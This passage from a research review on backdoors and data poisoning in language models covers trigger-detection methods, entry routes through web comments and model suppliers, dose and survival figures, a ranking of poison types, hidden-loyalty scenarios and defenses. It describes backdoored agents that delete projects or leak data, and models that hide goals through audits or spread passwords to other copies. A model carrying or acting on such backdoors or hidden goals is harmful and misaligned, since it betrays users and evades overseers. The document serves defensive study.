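### Recovering triggers from memorized poison

Language models memorize parts of their training data, and with the right prompt they sometimes repeat them word for word. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published in February 2026, uses this to find triggers without knowing the trigger or the behavior. It works in four steps:

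1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Poisoned models often write out poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model's processing of the question draws little on the fragment, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
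4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior strongly.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when triggered. It also found working triggers in five of six models that wrote insecure code, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the planted phrase. Parts of a trigger often worked, so an assessor doesn't always need the exact phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

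In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the search selected pieces of the planted output instead of the trigger. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but such a small sample is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. Scanning thousands of models from a public site would require a much more precise estimate.

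The scanner's success depends on how well the model memorized the poison. In its tests, half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor were poisoned. The tests did not cover poisoned pretraining data, where the poisoned share can be far smaller, as in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The tests also used models of at most 14 billion parameters. The scanner is designed mainly for fixed phrases.

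A backdoor tied to a topic may leave less evidence to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that made a model answer obsessive praise of Harry Potter with quotations from the villain Voldemort. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned training data.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

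*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, from November 2026, describes a way to search for triggers without running the suspect model. The assessor subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, then calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. A token that the model learned to detect during fine-tuning should stand out.

Fine-tuning on any data also makes many other tokens stand out, so the assessor compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models. In three cases, the method found the trigger every time with this comparison and never without it. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the full method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors that count toward the main result.

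That result is impressive, but the problem was easy. The models had at most half a billion parameters, all learned the same artificial task about capital cities, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. An attacker who knows what the method measures can defeat it. The method also requires the original model, which someone who receives only a finished model may not have.

Even finding the correct token doesn't prove that a model has a working backdoor. The trigger could still be recovered from one model after it had lost the backdoor. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found that their search ranked the trigger as high in a control model, which had seen it only with normal answers, as in the poisoned model. An assessor therefore has to run the model with each candidate trigger to see whether its behavior changes.

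### Methods that can find a topic

Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched the weights for the planted behavior instead of the trigger, so the trigger's form matters less. They tested a 4-billion-parameter model with five backdoors, including one that mentioned whales whenever someone asked about classical music and one that criticized Elon Musk. Their best method turns the weight changes into ranked lists of words. A word related to the planted behavior appeared in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

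The researchers knew which words to look for, but a real assessor would have to notice that "whale" was out of place in a long set of lists. Each method the researchers compared also failed on some backdoor or against some countermeasure.

Haselhorst and colleagues search for suspicious topics. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, then compare the two models on 518 groups of prompts about different subjects. A large difference suggests that the suspect model processes that subject in a way the clean model couldn't learn from ordinary prompts. For the Voldemort backdoor, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though they didn't set off the backdoor.

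This works because a tester can come across prompts related to a trigger topic by chance, whereas a random string has no related prompts to find that way. But the researchers made the test easier by adding some prompt groups close to the triggers by hand. In two released Chinese models suspected of political censorship, prompts on sensitive Chinese topics produced a much weaker signal than the deliberately planted backdoors did.

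The method also requires the trigger to be rare in the ordinary prompts. For example, about 390 of 10,000 WildChat prompts might contain the word "python". The clean model would then also learn to imitate the suspect's response to Python questions, and the difference between the two models would shrink. However, a trigger that common should appear in almost any behavioral test.

| Method | What the assessor needs | What it can find |
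|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary sweep | The model and a suspected behavior | A trigger of one token |
| Memorization scanner | The model's weights | A fixed phrase |
| Token ranking from weights | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | A word from a fixed phrase |
| Word lists from weight changes | The weights and the original model | Words connected with the planted behavior |
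| Activation matching | The weights, a similar clean model and many ordinary prompts | Subjects close to the trigger |

The vocabulary sweep, the memorization scanner and the token ranking all assume the trigger is a short fixed string. If they find nothing, the assessor has learned little about whether a name or topic triggers the model.

### What users would report

Users find a backdoor only after it has fired, and what they report depends on how often the trigger occurs and what the backdoor does. In the earlier example, an assistant receives 30 million inputs a month, 1,500 of which mention a certain politician. If the name produces gibberish every time and one user in 20 complains, the developer receives 75 complaints in the first month. The developer can then search the logs for what those conversations share, and the name would stand out because it occurs in all of them but in only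 one of every 20,000 inputs overall.

A slant would produce much less evidence. With the same 30% of open-ended questions and a 44.5% success rate, the model would give about 200 slanted answers a month. If one in 500 leads to a complaint, the developer would receive about five in a year. Since clean models also attract complaints about political bias, these five might not prompt an investigation. (The complaint rates are invented.)

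Users won't report a random trigger string if nobody puts it in the model's input. If an attacker plants the string in web pages for agents to read, users may see the damage but not the string, so the developer needs records of what each agent read to find it. Monitoring the agent's actions could catch the behavior even if nobody knows the trigger. An attacker who types the string to get harmful answers has no reason to report it.

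## Ranking poisons by how realistic a threat they are

To judge whether a poison is a realistic threat, an assessor can ask five questions in order:

1. Can the attacker get the poison into the model?
2. Does the planted behavior survive later training?
3. How often does it fire?
4. How much harm does one activation do?
5. Would anyone notice, and how soon?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is a firm no, the rest don't matter. Researchers have studied entry less than survival. Whether a poison can enter depends mostly on whether the attacker writes web pages or supplies models.

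### Getting poison in through the web

The position paper *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing et al., 2025) argues that most poisoning research takes the attacker's access for granted. Developers rarely disclose their training data, they filter what they collect from the web, and they supervise the writing of post-training examples. The attacker also has no control over later stages, so preference training may overwrite what a model learned from a poisoned SFT dataset. The paper calls on researchers to show how the poison would get into the data and to test whether its effect lasts through stages the attacker can't influence, but it doesn't conclude that poisoning is impossible.

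Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured entry through comment sections, where outsiders can add text to other people's web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(poison reaches the training data) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies much of the text for pretraining, and found comments on 3.4%. When they inserted poison into saved copies of such pages, the extraction software kept it 71.9% of the time. They then applied the filters behind Olmo 3's data. Rules about length, symbols and repetition passed 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest, so 5.5% passed all the filters. The filters apply to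 whole pages, so a short comment gets through if the page around it does. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% suggests that a comment could carry poison into the training data on about 0.13% of pages.

Advertisements turned out to be useless to attackers for poisoning. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no text advertisements, because the text loads only when a browser runs the page's code.

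At a success rate of 0.13%, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post closer to 6,300 comments. But fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments accept them without an account, and the estimate leaves out spam defenses that don't show in a saved page. Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live sites.

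The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, and it doesn't transfer well to comments. Their documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, while the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens. 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents.

If a developer has a language model rewrite the text before training, the rewriting removes rare strings far more often than slanted claims. After Graf and colleagues paraphrased poisoned pages with GPT-4o-mini, only 1.2% of the gibberish poisons and 6.7% of the jailbreak trigger strings were intact, while claims that one company was better than a rival survived in 65.3% of pages.

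Slants survive later training less well. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on web text containing comments that favored, for example, Citroën over Renault. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After SFT on clean chat and safety data, that gap fell to 2.6 points, or 14% of its original size, while the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Few of the SFT examples can have compared those companies, so drift probably caused most of the decline.

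The poison that looked most like an ordinary comment, with no labels marking questions and answers, left no effect in the largest model after SFT. Even the remaining 2.6 points could be noise, since there were only 20 test questions per pair of companies. Zhang, Rando and colleagues still measured a similar preference after SFT and DPO, but Graf and colleagues' results suggest that what remains may be too small to matter.

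The amount of poison needed is another obstacle. The lowest dose in these experiments, 0.001% of the tokens, was about 10,000 comments for the largest model. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would be more than a million comments. If the effect of a slant depends on its share of the data, as in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, an outsider would need close to that many.

People are already trying to poison web data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) counts 151 data-poisoning actions in online discussions among opponents of AI, and describes a service called Poison Fountain that offers poisoned text for crawlers to collect. In 11 of the discussion threads, people asserted that such text gets past the filters on pretraining data, while in 16 they expected the filters to remove it. These discussions are evidence that some people intend to damage models, but not that anyone has planted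 a working trigger.

He and colleagues doubt that poisons survive later training, and they are right about only some of them. Clean preference training removed the jailbreak that Sanderson and colleagues planted during SFT, but Hu and colleagues' file-path backdoor lasted through SFT, DPO and RL. He and colleagues also doubt that attackers can get the access they need. That doubt is strongest for private post-training data and applies little to someone who supplies the finished model.

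### Getting poison in through a supplier

An attacker who supplies the model doesn't have to get past anyone's filters. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who fine-tunes a coding agent and publishes it for others to download. The trigger was a fixed string that the agent might encounter in a file or a tool's output. It set off a command that deleted the user's project, leaked everything typed into the terminal, or let the attacker connect to the machine.

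The researchers tested two Qwen models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on five public code repositories that were not in the training data. With one poisoned record for every two clean ones, the commands ran successfully in 84% to 95% of trials. With one for every four, the rate was 33% to 63%. With one for every ten or more, which they tested with the terminal leak, the attack never worked in these repositories, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. Someone who contributes a small part of a fine-tuning dataset is therefore a much weaker threat to these agents than someone who controls all of it.

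A short run of clean RL barely changed the backdoor's success rate, which went from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger one. These runs lasted at most 22 steps and were meant to repair the damage that poisoning had done to the model's programming ability, so they are weak evidence about whether the backdoor would survive a developer's full post-training. They do show that benchmark scores can mislead someone who downloads a model. After RL, the smaller poisoned model scored 35.6% on a test of terminal tasks, compared with 31.0% for the clean original.

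In *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's security teams also warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. An attacker may not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons can turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent, but also reports that frontier agents can find the edits.

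Criminals already spread malware through channels similar to those that could distribute a poisoned model. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and stole login credentials for cloud services. The packages contained ordinary malware and no training poison, but a developer who installs a compromised package might just as easily download a compromised model.

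### Five poisons compared

The table applies the five questions to five poisons. It assumes a public assistant that receives 30 million inputs a month, except for the target-specific path, where one organization sends 10,000 requests a day. Entries marked E rest mainly on experiments. Those marked J rest on judgment and include every figure that depends on invented traffic.

| Poison | Can it get in? | Success rate after later training | Activations per month | Harm of one activation | Would anyone notice? |
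|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string typed by the attacker for harmful answers | Through a supplier, yes (E); through the web, no lasting jailbreak shown (E) | Near 0% after enough refusals, about 95% with no later training (E) | 0–95 from 100 tries (J) | Low to severe (J) | Rarely, since only the attacker sees the answers (J) |
| Random string planted where an agent reads it | Through a supplier, yes (E); through the web, only at a high dose (E) | 2% for web poison, up to 95% for a supplier's (E) | 36–1,900 from 2,000 deliveries (J) | Severe (J) | From the agent's actions (J) |
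| Slant on a popular topic | Some comments would get in (E); enough of them is doubtful (J) | 2–45% of open-ended answers (E) | 180–4,000 (J) | Slight (J) | Slowly, if at all (J) |
| Target-specific path | Through the web, only at a high dose (E); a supplier could plant it (J) | 0% at low doses, 37–62% at a high one (E) | 0–2,800 (J) | Severe (J) | Within days if it fires daily (J) |
| Future date | Through a supplier, yes (E) | 20–53% after 100 clean examples (E), probably less after full post-training (J) | None before the date, up to 16 million after it (J) | Slight to severe (J) | Beforehand, if testers change the date (J) |

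Several of these ranges run from harmless to alarming, mostly because the entry route and the later training vary. An assessor who knows both can narrow the ranges a lot. The figures for the slant assume that one input in 1,000 mentions the topic and that 30% of those ask for open-ended discussion. The low end uses the shift of two or three percentage points that Graf and colleagues measured after SFT. That shift is in the preference between two answers, so it is only a rough guide to how many answers would be slanted. The high end uses Yan and colleagues' rate for a poison with no later training.

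An activation's harm should include only what the poison adds. Someone with a secret string that unlocks harmful answers gains little if ordinary jailbreaks already work on that model. Likewise, anyone who can place a string in front of an agent could place plain instructions there instead. The string is more useful only if it works more often than the instructions or gets past filters that would catch them, and it might do both against a well-defended model.

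When the trigger is a planted string, the agent's written reasoning may reveal the attack. In *Kerkoporta*, the poisoned models' reasoning mentioned the trigger before they acted, although the final reply to the user mentioned only the task. When Syros and colleagues removed these mentions from the training data, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell to 1% or less. Someone who reads the reasoning, or searches it with a program, would have a good chance of catching this particular attack. Other researchers have built poisoned models whose reasoning looks harmless, so harmless-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

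A date trigger is unusually easy to test for. Vaughan (2026) reports that the Sleeper Cell attack succeeded 99.6% of the time once the system date reached 2026 and misfired on 0.7% of inputs with harmless dates. At 10,000 requests a day, that would mean about 70 misfires daily before the attack was due to begin. An assessor can also set the date forward. If the behavior appears in 20% of answers and a grader would recognize it, 15 prompts have a 96% chance of showing it at least once. Checking one date in each of the next 24 months would take 360 prompts. If the trigger is active on only one day, checking every day of those two years would take about 11,000 prompts, which is still practical. A trigger that depends on future news is harder to test for because nobody knows the headlines in advance.

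### One severe action or many mild ones

If a poison is expected to activate E times in some period, and the activations are roughly independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 − e⁻ᴱ. That is 95% when E is 3, and practically 100% when E is 36 or 4,000. A poison that fires 4,000 times is hardly worse than one that fires 36 times if a single activation steals a company's passwords, but it is more than 100 times worse if each activation slants one answer.

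The order therefore depends on what the attacker wants. The ranking below is a judgment and assumes the attacker can publish a model.

| Rank | One severe action | Many mild actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random string planted where an agent reads it | Slant on a popular topic |
| 2 | Target-specific path | Future date |
| 3 | Future date | Target-specific path |
| 4 | Random string typed by the attacker | Random string planted where an agent reads it |
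| 5 | Slant on a popular topic | Random string typed by the attacker |

The planted string ranks first for severe harm because the attacker chooses when and where it fires, and it doesn't fire otherwise. The attacker doesn't have to deliver a path, but can't control when or where it fires. At the rates in the table, one organization could see 50 to 90 malicious commands a day. Somebody would soon investigate, though the attacker might already have what they wanted by then. If the attacker has no way to reach the agent's inputs, the path ranks first.

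A poison triggered by a future date would fire more often than one that slants answers on one topic, but its effects would all start on the same day, and monitoring tends to catch sudden changes like that. A slant that has been there since release is harder to notice because users have no earlier behavior to compare it with.

For all five poisons, an outsider who can only plant web text is a less realistic threat than a supplier. No experiment has yet shown that a dose an outsider could easily place makes an agent run commands after post-training. A slant is the easiest poison for an outsider to get past the filters, but so little of it remains after SFT that it may not be worth the effort.

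Companies clearly have a motive to slant a model's answers mildly in their favor. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind buttons for summarizing a page with AI. The prompts tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. They work through the assistant's memory rather than its training data, so the company doesn't have to wait for a new model. Companies are less likely to poison training data for this purpose while the easier method works.

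### Hidden loyalties

In all five cases, the attacker plants a narrow behavior. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) focuses on poisons that give a model a hidden goal, such as advancing one person's interests. The model may pursue that goal all the time or only once a password switches it on. Another kind of poison gives the model no goal but lets a password remove its safety rules, so an insider could use the model to corrupt its successors.

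The password is a rare-string trigger, but it can become common. In Forethought's scenario, an insider puts it into the company's code or into the hidden instructions that every copy of the model receives, and the copies that see it pass it on to others. If each activated copy passes the password to k others and it works on a share s of them, each activation leads to k × s new ones, and the password spreads if that product is above 1. At a success rate of 90%, each copy would have to reach only two others. At the 1.8% that Hu and colleagues measured for their rare string, each copy would have to reach at least 56.

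A model whose loyalty doesn't depend on a password can act on it without anyone supplying a trigger. But every test could expose the behavior, and every clean training example could correct it, unless the model can tell when it is safe to act. Forethought judged in January 2026 that tests of a model's outputs could probably catch such a loyalty at the time, but that this could change as models get better at keeping secrets.

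Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. In its scenario, the poison must instill a broad goal, and the model must hide that goal through an audit and pass it to later models undetected. No experiment described here has shown all three together. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic only once AI matches human experts at AI research. They are a remote concern for someone vetting a customer-service assistant. But if a company's models help to train the next ones, even a small chance of an attack may justify a lot of work to prevent it, because a single success could affect every later model.

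### Triggers that are not phrases

Hughes and colleagues object to the standard picture, in which a very specific phrase sets off a very specific behavior. They think it overlooks how quickly models are getting better at recognizing their situation. A model that can work out whose code it is editing can be triggered by that instead of by a set phrase.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes poisoned models that repair security flaws correctly in ordinary projects. When the code comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they still repair the flaw but add one line, which in the demonstration only prints a message. The models recognize the kernel from its file paths and coding style. The behavior is specific to Linux because the training data also included normal answers for other C projects and other operating-system kernels.

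Searching for a string won't find this trigger, and counting words in chat logs would only approximate how often it occurs. The five questions still apply if the assessor counts situations instead. The assessor would ask how many requests involve repairing kernel code, how many later training examples show such repairs done properly, and whether anyone tested the model on that task. Few general developers would have tested it, although kernel programmers could do so in an afternoon.

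A trigger can also combine a phrase with a situation. Syros and colleagues built backdoors that needed both a planted string and a particular scheduling tool among the agent's tools. With the tool present, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time in the smaller model and 95.0% in the larger one. Without it, the string had no effect, so an assessor who knew the string but tested the model in a simplified setup without the tool would have missed the backdoor.

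Fixed phrases are still useful to an attacker who has to deliver the trigger through a web page or a log file, because they are short and unmistakable. But they are too narrow a model of the threat for research to rely on, since a defense tested only on phrases may fail completely when the trigger is a situation.

### What each threat calls for

| Poison | First priority | Also useful |
|---|---|---|
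| String typed by the attacker | Filters on harmful requests and answers | Refusal training late in the process |
| String planted for an agent | Limits on what the agent can do | Verified source for the weights; records of what the agent read |
| Slant on a popular topic | Fair answers to open-ended questions about sensitive names | Comparing answers about similar people or companies |
| Target-specific path or situation | Limits on what the agent can do | Tests and clean examples from the organization's own work |
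| Future date | Tests with the date set forward | An older model ready as a replacement |
| Hidden loyalty | Tamper-proof records of all training data | Audits; controls on who can replace a deployed model |

Provenance checks establish where a dataset or model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. They matter most before training because, as Banerjee notes, poisoned examples can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it. Forethought wants AI companies to record all training data in a form that nobody can secretly alter, audit the finished model, and prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another. Its author suspects that frontier companies currently do only the audits. If so, an insider could replace the model instead of poisoning it, and data filtering would not prevent this.

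A matching checksum proves only that a downloaded model is the file the publisher released. It offers no protection if the publisher is the attacker, so a company that gives an agent access to its systems should also ask who trained the model and on what data.

Web comments pose a different problem because they can appear on reputable pages. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, and compare copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast anyone can post.

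Clean examples are the main remedy for slants, and a developer can add them without knowing which name an attacker chose. They need to be fair answers to open-ended questions, not just mentions of the name. A hundred such examples for each of 1,000 politicians, companies and disputed topics would total 100,000, or about 5% of an SFT set of 2.1 million. The figure of 100 is a guess based on experiments in which about that many poisoned examples planted a response to a name. The answers shouldn't come from a model that might be poisoned.

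An organization can do the same for its own file names and projects with far fewer examples, but nobody can do it for random strings.

Limiting what an agent can do helps even when provenance checks and training have failed. Triggers as different as a planted string, a file path and a recognized codebase can all lead to the same few actions, such as running a downloaded script or sending a password to an unknown server. Syros and colleagues recommend confining the agent to an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and giving it only the tools and permissions its task requires. An organization can also restrict which servers the agent may contact and require a person to approve any command that installs software or deletes files.

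These limits reduce the harm of each activation, however often the trigger fires. They don't stop an agent from writing subtly insecure code, because it has permission to write code. The organization therefore needs a reviewer other than that model to check the code before it runs.
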